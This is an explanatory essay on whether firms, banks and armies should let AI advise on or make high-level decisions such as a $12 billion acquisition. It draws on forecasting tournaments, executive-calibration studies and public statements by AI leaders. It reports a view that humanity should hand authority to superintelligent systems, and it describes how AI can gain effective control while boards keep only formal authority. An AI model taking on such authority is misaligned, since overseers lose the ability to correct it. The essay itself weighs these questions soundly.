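# Delegating High-Level Decisions in Large Institutions to AI

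## What it means to delegate a high-level decision to a machine

In large firms, banks and armies, a few people at the top make the most serious decisions. Delegating a high-level decision to artificial intelligence (AI) means giving a computer system the power to make one of these decisions. Leaders have used software to inform their decisions for decades. The newer question is whether software should continue to advise them or decide in their place.

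Suppose a manufacturer with yearly sales of $30 billion can buy a competitor for $12 billion, mostly with borrowed money. A machine could take part in that decision to five different degrees.

1. It supplies facts. The directors ask what the competitor owes and what buyers paid for similar firms, and the machine answers.
2. It lists options: buy the whole company, buy only its battery division, propose a joint venture, or wait a year.
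3. It recommends one option, with a price and its reasons.
4. It decides subject to a human veto. The machine settles on a bid and sends it on Friday unless the board stops it.
5. It decides alone. The machine bids, negotiates and commits the company's money under powers that the board granted beforehand.

A machine that supplies facts, lists options or recommends one is advising, since a person still makes the choice. Delegation begins with the veto arrangement, because the bid then goes out unless someone stops it. The boundary is not sharp, since directors who see four options will seldom think of a fifth, and a board with two days to check six months of analysis can make little use of a veto. A machine can therefore gain real authority, meaning effective control over the outcome, while the board keeps formal authority, the recognised right to decide.

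### What makes a decision high-level

A high-level decision is rare, costly to reverse, slow to show its result and open to dispute about its aims. The acquisition fits this description. The manufacturer may buy a company of this size only once in a decade. Selling it again after merging the factories and staff would lose a great deal of money. It will take years to judge whether the purchase succeeded, and even then nobody can observe how the manufacturer would have done without it. The directors may also disagree about the purpose of the purchase, if one wants growth and another wants less debt.

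*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) describes strategic choice in similar terms. Information is incomplete, moves are often irreversible, and nobody can check a judgement until long after it is made. The paper contrasts this with chess and protein folding, where the goal is fixed and researchers can verify the answer.

The marks matter because people come to trust automated systems mostly through repetition. For example, a large bank may use software to check millions of card payments a day for fraud, and the bank and its customers agree on what counts as a mistake. If the software blocks a legitimate purchase, the customer complains and the bank lifts the block. If it approves a fraudulent one, the cardholder usually disputes the charge within weeks.

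Order execution is similar. Once a fund manager has decided to sell two million shares, software splits the order into small pieces and spreads them over the day to avoid pushing the price down. By evening the manager can compare the average price with the market's. The software makes thousands of real choices about how to carry out the sale, but the manager made the decision to sell.

A bank's daily risk limits are harder to classify. The bank might require that, by its own statistical estimate, a trading desk lose more than $50 million on no more than one trading day in a hundred. Software can then reset the desk's permitted positions every morning, and the bank can easily undo a change the next day. The bank also gets some feedback within a year, because a sound estimate should produce two or three larger losses in about 250 trading days. But the losses that sink banks are much rarer.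 The bank must wait four years, on average, to see a loss that should occur once in a thousand trading days. The $50 million figure reflects how much risk the owners will accept for the sake of profit, and traders, directors and supervisors disagree about that.

The sensible view is that adjusting positions under a ceiling is routine, while choosing the ceiling is a high-level decision. But the distinction is imperfect, because software that relaxes its assumptions slightly each morning can, over a year, expose the bank to a risk that nobody voted on.

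### Language models and agents

Earlier machine learning dealt mainly with well-defined numerical problems. A large language model (LLM) learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, and developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers. The resulting model can read a contract, summarise a competitor's accounts or argue for a price. An AI agent is a system, often built around an LLM, that takes actions over many steps towards a goal. It could search the competitor's filings, value the company, then draft and send a bid. The strongest models of late 2026 have solved mathematical problems that specialists had long failed to solve. The Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that such breakthroughs have convinced insiders that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is imminent.

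The same model can be used at any of the five degrees. The difference between a recommended bid and an actual one is whether the company has given the agent permission to send it. An institution can get that permission wrong whether the system is weak or strong.

### The argument for letting a machine decide

The case for delegation rests on five premises:

1. Executives' cognitive limits are costly to the institutions they run.
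2. Machines judge better than executives on the questions that matter.
3. Machines are reliable enough to decide, and someone can show that they are.
4. Machines serve the institution's aims.
5. Someone can still answer for the result.

The premise about cognitive limits goes back to Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who developed the idea of bounded rationality. Simon argued that people have limited knowledge, attention and ability to calculate, so they settle for what is good enough. Csaszar and colleagues note that organisations can make this worse, because hierarchy and internal politics bias which information reaches decision-makers.

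The same researchers also tested judgement directly in a forecasting tournament. They had language models, 346 managers and three trained investors predict which of thirty technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money, before the outcomes were known. The best model put about 79 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with roughly 60 per cent for the best human forecaster. An acquisition requires this kind of foresight, but it also requires things the tournament left out, since every project had the same measure of success and the results were known as soon as fundraising closed.

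The premise about reliability concerns how bad a system's failures are and whether anyone can foresee them, which average accuracy doesn't measure. If a system picks the better of two companies four times in five, its mistakes may be harmless, or one may bankrupt the buyer. Aims and answerability have little to do with skill. A highly capable machine might pursue growth when the owners wanted security. It might also pursue the owners' aims but make one terrible purchase, leaving the shareholders with nobody to dismiss.

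All five premises must be true. If each has an 80% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). They are not fully independent, since a machine with better judgement may also fail less often, but the calculation shows that claims can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true.

Asking a machine for advice requires much less justification than delegating the decision to it. The executives must have some gap in their knowledge that better information could fill, but nobody has to show that the gap does more harm than replacing them would. The machine doesn't have to judge better than the board, as long as it notices enough that the board missed to justify the hours spent reading its output.

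A machine that makes worse decisions than a board can still improve the board's decisions as an adviser, if the directors are good enough at telling its sound recommendations from its unsound ones. Suppose the board alone makes the right call on six of every ten proposed acquisitions, and the machine on only five. Handing the decision to the machine would make the results worse. But if the machine only advises, and the directors accept nine-tenths of its sound recommendations and reject half of its unsound ones, they are right in 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7 cases out of ten. If they reject only a tenth of the unsound recommendations, the total falls to 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5, and they would do better without the machine.

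So advice is useful only if the people who receive it can tell good advice from bad, and they may overestimate their ability to do so. In the Kickstarter tournament, teams that combined people and AI did no better than the best model working alone.

To justify giving a machine the decision, its supporters also have to show that it does better alone than the board would with its advice. A machine that is right in seven cases of ten does better than the unaided board, which is right in six. But if the directors kept the decision, used the machine as an adviser, and filtered its recommendations as well as in the more favorable example, they would be right in 0.9 × 7 + 0.5 × 3 = 7.8 cases.

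The remaining premises are also weaker if the machine only advises. A company could lose everything if a machine with signing powers bid ten times the proper price, but would lose only an hour and suffer some embarrassment if an adviser recommended the same bid. Directors can allow for an adviser's bias towards growth once they know about it, whereas a machine that decides must be given the right aims beforehand. If the directors disagree about those aims, someone has to settle the dispute first, which is a good part of the decision. Shareholders also know whom to blame when directors take advice, because the directors still approve the purchase.

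### Who holds which position

The idea of a machine chief executive is older than the academic field of AI. Over lunch at Bell Labs in 1943, the mathematician Alan Turing told the engineer Claude Shannon that he had no interest in developing a powerful brain. He joked that a "mediocre brain" would do, like that of the man who ran AT&T, the telephone company that owned the laboratory. Turing's machine would take in facts about commodity prices and stocks and then say whether to buy or sell. Csaszar and colleagues, who take the story from Andrew Hodges's 1983 biography of Turing, read it as a description of an AI chief executive. But the task is closer to trading than to running a telephone company, because the question comes up daily and the answer soon shows a profit or a loss.

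Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the economist Tyler Cowen "shame on me" if OpenAI did not become the first big company with an AI chief executive (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler, 2025). When Cowen suggested that he meant only parts of the company, Altman replied, "No, the whole thing." He was willing to keep the public side of the role and leave the machine the work of "actually making the good decisions". He expected a lack of trust to slow this down, since people prefer a human even where the machine is better. Decisions such as large acquisitions, though, depend on a good deal of intangible knowledge. Altman said in the same interview that OpenAI brings in human experts for this kind of knowledge when it needs to understand countries such as Saudi Arabia as partners, and that he did not expect GPT-6, then unreleased, to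 supply it.

By July 2026 Altman had changed his position. According to The Next Web's *Eight months ago Altman wanted an AI CEO*, he said on another podcast that people "don't really want an AI CEO" and want to know which person is responsible for a company's decisions. He added that AI systems struggle deeply with a kind of judgement that people are very good at. Better systems could overcome this second objection, but the first is about accountability and would remain however capable AI became. The Next Web also observed that a message about irreplaceable humans is convenient for Altman, whose products are blamed for job cuts.

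In 2023, the economist Anton Korinek went as far as Altman's earlier position, predicting that it will become possible to automate everything chief executives can do. Williams (2023), in *Emmett Shear, OpenAI’s 3rd chief executive in 3 days*, reports that forecast alongside the view of Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim head, who came closer to wanting AI as an adviser only. Shear wrote that most of the job is "very automatable", including detecting problems and giving feedback, but that there remain "the occasional key decisions you can't replace". This nearly reverses Altman's division of labour, which left the speeches to a human and the decisions to AI.

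In November 2026 a related dispute arose about society at large. Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents draw an analogy to self-driving cars, arguing that people should let the machine drive once statistics show it is safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and Altman said that he wanted people to have agency over the future. The analogy also fits corporate decisions poorly, because cars make millions of trips, enough to produce such statistics, while no company makes enough large acquisitions to do the same.

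Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that society would want to turn life-critical cases over to AI, but that people would want to stay in charge of many other decisions even if they decided less well than AI. After the Axios report, he called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that society should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or ...". On that view, a machine could satisfy the premises about judgement and reliability and still have no right to decide.

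Others doubt that a machine can serve even as an adviser. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), an article on military command, argues that AI can neither reliably complement nor replace people in reading a strategic situation. It builds on the American strategist John Boyd's description of decision-making as a loop of observation, orientation, decision and action. During orientation, commanders use their experience and culture to make sense of what they see, and the article argues that systems that find patterns in past data cannot replace this. Their predictions get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war. The article also expects the line between machine prediction and human judgment to blur, which would make it hard to keep the machine as only an adviser. Confining automated decisions to the tactical level would then do little to contain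 their effects on strategy.

The article appeared in July 2022, before language models that can argue a case in prose came into wide use, and its account of what machines can do is now dated, though its point about sparse data is less so. The article also acknowledges that human decisions under such conditions are far from perfect, so poor machine forecasts are a reason to keep a human commander only if the commander's own forecasts are better.

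## The limits of executives and of the organisations around them

The case for delegation starts from the premise that executives' cognitive limits harm the institutions they run. The limits are easy to demonstrate, but the harm is much harder to show because institutions have spent centuries building staffs and procedures to work around such limits. For example, an excellent secretary may make up for a chief executive's poor memory.

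### Settling for good enough

Simon objected to the economists' picture of a manager who knows every option, foresees every consequence and picks the most profitable course. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described someone who examines options one at a time and stops at the first that meets a standard, which he later called satisficing. The standard rises when good options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce.

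To optimise, the manufacturer's board would have to compare its $12 billion purchase with every other use of the money, including buying companies nobody had considered, under every plausible path of interest rates and battery prices. A satisficing board might ask for a return of at least 10% and debts below three times yearly earnings, look at four companies and bid for the first that passes. It may miss a better company. But another year of searching costs money, and a rival may buy the one it would have bid for in the meantime, so stopping early can make sense.

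In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon pointed out that nobody had directly observed firms doing what the theory of perfect rationality requires, such as expanding output until the last unit earns exactly what it costs. The facts that economists cited as evidence for that theory also fitted his own. For example, customers generally buy less of a product when its price rises, but the economist Gary Becker had argued that they would do so under many decision rules, including some irrational ones.

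Simon accepted that the older theory might work well enough in stable markets close to perfect competition. He thought the case for replacing it was strongest where the future is uncertain and firms have to outguess one another, which is where most high-level decisions arise.

These limits are not in themselves a reason to prefer machines. Simon wrote of the limited computational powers of both "men and computers", and described two ways to build a usable decision tool. The designer can simplify the problem until a computer can calculate the best answer, or keep more of the real world and accept an answer that is good enough. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) similarly argues that current AI systems may relax some constraints while leaving others, such as the choice of objectives, unresolved.

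Bounded rationality covers several limits. People can take in only so much each second, hold only so much in mind and work only so many hours. They also misjudge what they have taken in. A remedy for one limit may not help with the others.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimated that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They took most of their data from earlier experiments and record books.

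Their simplest case is a fast typist copying a manuscript at 120 words a minute, or two words a second. At five characters a word, that makes ten keystrokes a second. Each character carries only about one bit, because a reader of English can often guess the next letter. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second.

Slow fingers could explain that result, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks in which people take in information before they move. A champion at solving Rubik's cubes blindfolded inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. The cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 per second. A memory champion who studied ones and zeros for five minutes recalled 1,467 digits, or about 5 bits per second. Another memorised a shuffled pack of cards at about 18 bits per second.

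Some entries in the same survey are well above 10 bits per second, including reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39. Part of the spread depends on what the researcher counts. According to *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025), speech carries about 39 bits per second when measured by its sounds and about 13 when measured by its words. *The restless brain* cites estimates for conscious awareness of 100 bits per second or less. The figure of 10 is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

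Other scientists dispute what the estimate measures. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a reply. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review that covers the reply, treats the estimate as contested. But Sauerbrei also told the newspaper that he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Directors do work such as reading contracts consciously, so his objection does little to raise the limit that applies to it.

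Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, describes what the measure leaves out, which bears more directly on executives. The measure counts only choices that change the outcome of a task, so a typist adds information by pressing a different key but not by pressing the same key harder. It also doesn't count what people already know. If a finance director says that a deal looks like the one in 2015, she transmits a few dozen bits, but colleagues who lived through 2015 recall months of trouble. Jiang also leaves open whether plans and meanings form inside the brain faster than anyone can express them.

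Meister answers, as Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that unconscious processing at much higher rates is possible in principle, but that nobody has produced an example. Colin Camerer, a behavioural economist at Caltech, suspects that experiments have failed to bring out what the brain can do, and wants researchers to study much more complicated tasks that people excel at. A takeover would be one such task, but nobody has measured its information rate.

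Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every task people now perform, simply because computing power doubles every two years. This reasoning is weak, whether or not the prediction is right. For decades, computers processed data millions of times faster than people but could not argue about the price of a company.

### Memory and the working week

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can hold seven items in mind at once, plus or minus two. *Artificial Stupidity* lists this limit among the main bottlenecks in human information processing. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan revised the estimate to about four, for tasks in which people cannot rehearse or group the items. Each item is a chunk, meaning anything the person treats as a unit. A novice sees a company's debt, cash and interest payments as three chunks, while an experienced banker may see them as one,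 a familiar kind of financial distress.

The limit matters most when considerations interact. A board could perhaps think through the six pairs that four considerations form, but ten considerations form 45 pairs. When a company buys a competitor, for example, the price affects the debt, the debt affects which factories must close, and the closures affect whether regulators approve the purchase. People also work through such chains one at a time, and Zheng and Meister note that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

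But directors considering an acquisition have spreadsheets, written analyses and months to review them, and a spreadsheet can track all 45 pairs. Working memory limits what a person notices unprompted, such as a link between two reports read three weeks apart, more than it limits what a group can work out on paper given enough time.

Executives have limited time for patient thought. Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School recorded the schedules of 27 chief executives of large companies between 2006 and 2018, in 15-minute blocks around the clock. *12-Year Study of CEO Schedules Reveals Executives Need to Improve Their Time Management* (Moore, 2018) reports that the executives worked an average of 62.5 hours a week and attended 37 meetings, which took about 72% of their working time. They spent 36% of their time reacting to events and 43% on the agenda they had set themselves.

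An executive who processes 10 bits per second would process 2.25 million bits (62.5 × 3,600 × 10), or about 280 kilobytes, in a 62.5-hour week. Meetings take 45 of those hours, leaving 17.5. An executive who spent all the remaining time reading, at 240 words a minute, would get through about 250,000 words, the length of two or three novels.

The two calculations don't quite agree. The typist calculation uses five bits per word, so reading at 240 words a minute would take in 20 bits per second, twice the supposed limit. The discrepancy matters little if the figures are used only to show scale. If a company's 50,000 employees each write 1,000 words a week, they produce 50 million words, and the chief executive could read at most one word in 200. Even if the executive could read five times as much, 97% would go unread.

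The figures cannot show that anyone decides badly as a result. Choosing one of four equally likely options takes two bits of information, and most of the 50 million words concern matters that no chief executive should handle. According to *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026), information has value when it can change a consequential choice, and the thousandth page on the competitor's leases probably can't. But missing one important page in the unread 99.5% would hurt the company.

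A language model can read all 50 million words, which could save executives time, but it may also produce more analysis than they can consider. A board that once received two studies of an acquisition could now receive forty. Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* extends this point, arguing that when analysis becomes easy to produce, it matters more to decide what deserves attention and to check that the analysis addresses the right problem.

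### Overconfidence and noise

The best evidence about executives' judgement comes from *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013), which analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of the American stock market, most of them from chief financial officers. The forecasts were collected in quarterly surveys from June 2001 to March 2011. Each respondent gave an expected return for the coming year, along with a low figure and a high figure. They were to choose these so that the return had a one-in-ten chance of being below the low figure and a one-in-ten chance of being above the high one. If respondents judged those chances accurately, the actual return should fall between the two figures 80% of the time.

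The actual return fell within the executives' 80% confidence ranges only 36% of the time, and 59% even in the calmest quarters. The executives were very badly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence far exceeded how often they were right. Their ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns had spanned 42.2 points. Only 3.4% of respondents gave a range wider than that.

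The sample has weaknesses. Usually only 5 to 8% of the people invited responded. All the forecasts made in one quarter share a single outcome, so the 13,300 forecasts test the executives against only about forty overlapping one-year periods, including the crash of 2008. The actual return would probably have fallen outside any reasonable range given in late 2007. The mismatch between the finance chiefs' ranges and past returns is harder to excuse, because they could have looked up those returns.

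Although predicting the stock market isn't a finance chief's job, Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own firms' projects. Their companies invested and borrowed more, and investment rose in the years after an overconfident finance chief took office. The researchers call this evidence suggestive and do not claim that overconfidence caused the spending. A company planning to expand might hire a bolder finance chief.

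Promotion may make the problem worse. Ben-David and colleagues cite a model by Goel and Thakor in which overconfident managers take large risks and either reach the top or lose their jobs, while cautious colleagues stay in the middle ranks. A board choosing among successful candidates sees only the people whose risks turned out well.

Professionals also disagree about the same case. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call this noise, and their 2021 book of that name describes an experiment at an insurance company in which underwriters independently set premiums for identical customers. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the median difference was 55% of the average of their two prices. That is roughly the gap between quotes of $8,000 and $14,000, so a customer's premium depended heavily on which underwriter was available.

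Nobody can run the same test on a real takeover, because only one board decides it, and only once. Kahneman and his co-authors argue that a unique decision is best treated as a repeated decision that happens only once, so noise affects it just as much. This is plausible but hard to check. Underwriters price hundreds of similar policies and their prices still differ widely, which gives little reason to expect closer agreement about a purchase that no board member has made before. On the other hand, a board debates a decision for months, while an underwriter works alone.

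### How problems and warnings travel upward

Problems reach executives through the people below them. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano modelled a firm in which workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to a manager, who has learned to solve some of the rarer ones and passes up whatever is left. Training everyone to handle everything would be wasteful, but asking for help takes time, so the best design balances how much people learn against how much they have to communicate.

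Suppose 10,000 problems arise in a company each week and each layer solves 90% of those it receives. The front line passes up 1,000, local managers pass up 100, and division heads pass up 10 to the chief executive. Ten problems a week is manageable even for someone who processes information very slowly. A hierarchy like this exists largely to limit how much knowledge and time the people at the top need.

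The same arrangement makes high-level decisions hard. By the time a problem reaches the top, three layers of competent people have failed to solve it, so executives handle the cases with the fewest precedents.

The workers in Garicano's model always know when a problem is beyond them. Real employees may not, and some who do know would rather keep quiet. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) cites the management scholar William Ocasio's view that decisions often fail because people don't notice or escalate a problem, rather than because they analyse it badly. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) notes that information may exist somewhere in an organisation without being available, interpretable or affordable where someone has to decide.

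If a warning has to pass through four layers of management, and each passes it on 80% of the time, it reaches the top only 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). The wording also softens on the way up. For example, an engineer writes that a plant has a one-in-five chance of missing its permit, her manager writes that some permit risk remains, and the board reads that the plant is on schedule.

The launch of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known case. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the booster rockets, advised NASA against launching in the cold expected the next morning. NASA managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center challenged the advice, and Thiokol's own managers withdrew it. The officials who made the final decision could easily have understood a one-page warning, but the presidential commission that investigated found that they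 did not know about the original recommendation. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

One disaster shows that losing a warning can do enormous harm even when the executives are capable, but it cannot show how often hierarchies lose vital information, because nobody investigates the lost warnings that turned out not to matter. An AI system that read the engineers' reports directly could get such a warning to executives without going through the managers in between. But it would also have to choose what to leave out, and *Behavioural feasible set* notes that machine summaries shape what reaches decision-makers just as human ones do.

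### Staffs, simple rules and persuasion

Defenders of existing arrangements can reply that no executive decides alone. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) describes how organisations relieve the limits of individuals through specialised work, channels of communication and stable expectations about what colleagues will do, and applies the idea to government agencies. In an acquisition, two hundred lawyers, accountants and bankers may read the documents. Investors then judge the deal by buying or selling shares, often within minutes of the announcement. An AI should therefore be compared with this whole system rather than with a single executive.

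The organisation around an executive helps a great deal with the limits of throughput and memory, since two hundred people can read two hundred times as much as one. It can also reduce noise, because averaging four people's independent judgments of a case halves the random scatter. It helps much less with overconfidence, because averaging four ranges that are all too narrow gives another narrow range. Committees also rarely average independent answers, since members talk first and the chief executive often speaks before they do. When a company buys another, the share price reacts only after the board has committed itself, and investors know less than the company about the plans behind the purchase.

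Ben-David and colleagues' survey of finance chiefs can't show how much executives' staffs help, because it was short and most replies came within two days. A company's considered forecast might be better calibrated than its finance chief's quick one.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer makes a different objection. He argues that when the future is deeply uncertain, people who ignore most of the information can do better than people who try to weigh it all. One of his favourite examples is the rule of dividing money equally among the available investments. *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared this rule with fourteen more elaborate models on seven datasets, and none did consistently better.

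The reason is estimation error. To find the best mix of 25 assets, an investor must estimate 25 average returns, 25 variances and 300 relationships between pairs of assets. With limited data, many of those 350 estimates will be badly wrong, and the model uses them as if they were right. Equal division requires no estimates, so it avoids these errors. The economists calculated that the elaborate approach would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, before it could be expected to outperform equal division. High-level decisions usually come with far less evidence than that. They also often involve what *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) calls ambiguity, where people are unsure how to frame the problem and so cannot put probabilities on the outcomes.

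Given Gigerenzer's objection, the fact that executives use little information doesn't imply that they decide badly. But the objection doesn't show that their particular rules are good. "Never let debt exceed three times earnings" may protect a company from errors in its own forecasts, while "buy whatever our main rival is about to buy" is just as simple and may ruin it. Software can use simple rules too, so the objection doesn't favour people over software. It is mostly a reason not to assume that whoever can process more information will judge better.

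Much of an executive's work is also persuasion and coordination. The chief executives in Porter and Nohria's study spent 61% of their working hours face to face with other people, which the *Harvard Business Review*, according to Moore, called the best way to exercise influence and learn what is really going on. If a company buys a competitor and the competitor's best engineers resign, the purchase will fail, and the chief executive may do more to prevent that in one dinner than in a month of analysis. Faster reading would add little to this kind of work. But a leader who must spend most of the week persuading people has little time to think, which is an argument for giving that leader better advice.

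The parts of the premise that hold up are that executives tend to be more certain than their knowledge justifies, and that organisations sometimes keep from them what they most need to hear. Both failings can plausibly cost a great deal, though nobody has reliably estimated the total. The estimates of how many bits people can process and how many items they can hold in memory add very little, because executives' staffs already work around most of those limits.

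That justifies asking a machine for advice, but it only weakly supports delegation, because some of the remedies are easy. A company could roughly triple the width of its finance chief's ranges, which would bring them close to the historical spread. It could ask four people to value a target separately before they meet, and let engineers write directly to the board. Anyone proposing to replace the executives should compare the machine with a company that has already done these things.

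## Whether machines judge strategy better than managers

Researchers have mostly made an easier comparison, between language models and individual managers or business students. They have tested three abilities: forecasting, such as estimating whether demand for batteries will double by 2030; choosing well in a game with written rules; and running an organisation over time, where each decision changes the choices available later. A company buying a competitor for $12 billion needs all three. The evidence that machines judge better than executives is good for forecasting, mixed for games and very thin for running an organisation.

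### The Kickstarter tournament

The most direct test is a tournament that Csaszar and colleagues ran in autumn 2025. People and models predicted which of thirty projects would raise the most money. All thirty launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions in advance, so no model could have learned the outcomes beforehand.

GPT-5 condensed each campaign page into about 500 words on the product, the team and the risks, leaving out the project's name and the money raised. People and models read the same summaries. Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons (30 × 29). For each comparison, it wrote an analysis of about 300 words and named a winner. The project with the most wins ranked first.

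Together, the 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each, and the researchers pooled their choices into a single ranking. The three investors were business-school students or recent graduates with experience in fields such as venture capital. Each ranked all thirty projects on paper, on camera and without software.

The main score was the rank correlation between the projects' predicted and actual order, which is 1 when they match exactly and about 0 when they are unrelated. It equals 1 − 6Σd²/(n³ − n), where n is the number of projects and d is the gap between a project's predicted and actual places. With thirty projects, a correlation of 0.74 corresponds to a typical error of about six places, 0.45 to about nine, and random guessing to about twelve.

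| Who ranked the projects | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 0.74 | 79% | over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, pooled | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | under 50% |
| Random order | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The last column compares the money raised by each ranker's five favourites with that raised by the five projects that did best. According to the paper's introduction, the best investor ordered roughly 60% of pairs correctly, but the detailed results give 67%, which fits the investor's rank correlation better.

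The gap between the best model and the managers is very unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between that model and the best investor is less certain, because a difference at least that large would appear about 6% of the time if the two were equally good. This comparison also slightly favors the model, since picking the best of about twenty models leaves more room for luck than picking the best of three investors.

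A company choosing a model that October could not have known which would score highest. The two Claude models did well on most standard tests but came near the bottom of the machine rankings, and a small version of Google's Gemma beat a much larger one. But the average model scored 0.51, so a company that picked one at random could expect to do slightly better than the best investor.

The managers do much better when judged by how much money their picks raised. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000 each, and the top five raised nearly nine-tenths of the total. The managers' five favourites raised 85% as much as the actual top five, about the same as the favourites of several leading models. Most of the managers' mistakes concerned mediocre projects, whose exact order hardly matters to an investor. This measure depends on very few projects, so the result could easily have been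 different. But it shows that ranking projects much more accurately can make very little difference to the money raised by the top picks.

Csaszar and colleagues repeated the test on 26 other projects, using only models. The correlations were slightly lower, and the models that had done best the first time mostly did well again. Nobody has repeated the comparison with people.

### Bots against professional forecasters

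In tournaments on predicting world events, machines have faced stronger human opponents. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, sets a team of ten professional forecasters against bots built around language models. Typical questions in spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question in the summer round. That is effectively a tie, since two equally good teams would usually differ by more. The professionals' lead had been 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and 1.25 in spring 2026.

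Despite the average result, four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot. A team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, so an institution that bought an ordinary bot would do much worse than the headline result suggests.

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues found to be unusually accurate. The institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) reports that by the autumn superforecasters scored 68.9 and the best specialised AI systems 68.8. Ordinary people scored 62.8, slightly more than general-purpose models with no special tuning.

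On this scale a perfect forecaster would score 100, and one who gave every event a 50% chance would score 50. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to events that all then happened would score 68.9, so the best forecasters, human or machine, are still far from certainty. Harford also points out that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the machines are answering different ones now. The institute adjusts for difficulty but admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time.

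Machines have also done well at forecasting company results. Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, compared earnings forecasts by the start-up Samaya with those of Wall Street analysts and found that Samaya's were better in 40 of 50 cases. If each case were a coin toss, a result that good would occur about once in 80,000 attempts. Luck is still a poor explanation, even though the 50 forecasts provide less evidence than 50 coin tosses would because the companies share the same economy.

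A board that wants to know how likely interest rates are to pass 5% next year can now get an answer from an AI that is about as good as a top human forecaster's. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters used to cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. But a board that buys a forecast may miss out on building scenarios, which Harford argues is valuable in itself because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the future together.

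### What would happen if the company bought it

Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge a difference between acquisitions and crowdfunding projects. Backers decide how much a Kickstarter project raises, and the forecaster has no influence over them. The value of an acquisition depends partly on what the buyer does next, including which factories it closes and whether it keeps the best engineers. They reply that companies also have to screen candidates, and that sorting through fifty possible targets closely resembles their tournament. That is fair, but it supports using a machine to draw up a shortlist more than letting one decide what to buy.

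To decide on the purchase, the board needs a conditional forecast, an estimate of what will happen if it takes a particular step. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary forecasting questions. The experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought that AI systems were still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional forecasting. They would not guess whether the systems did better or worse than an average intelligent person. The institute is working on a better test.

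Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a board, because it doesn't separate the effects of a decision from the circumstances in which companies tend to make it. Suppose 50 companies are in growing markets and 50 are in shrinking ones. Forty of the companies in growing markets make a large acquisition, as do ten of those in shrinking markets. Profits rise at 60% of the companies in growing markets and 20% of those in shrinking markets, whether or not they buy anything. That means profits rise at 26 of the 50 buyers and 14 of the 50 others. A forecaster who knew only whether a company was buying would correctly give buyers a higher chance of rising profits, even though buying has no effect on profits.

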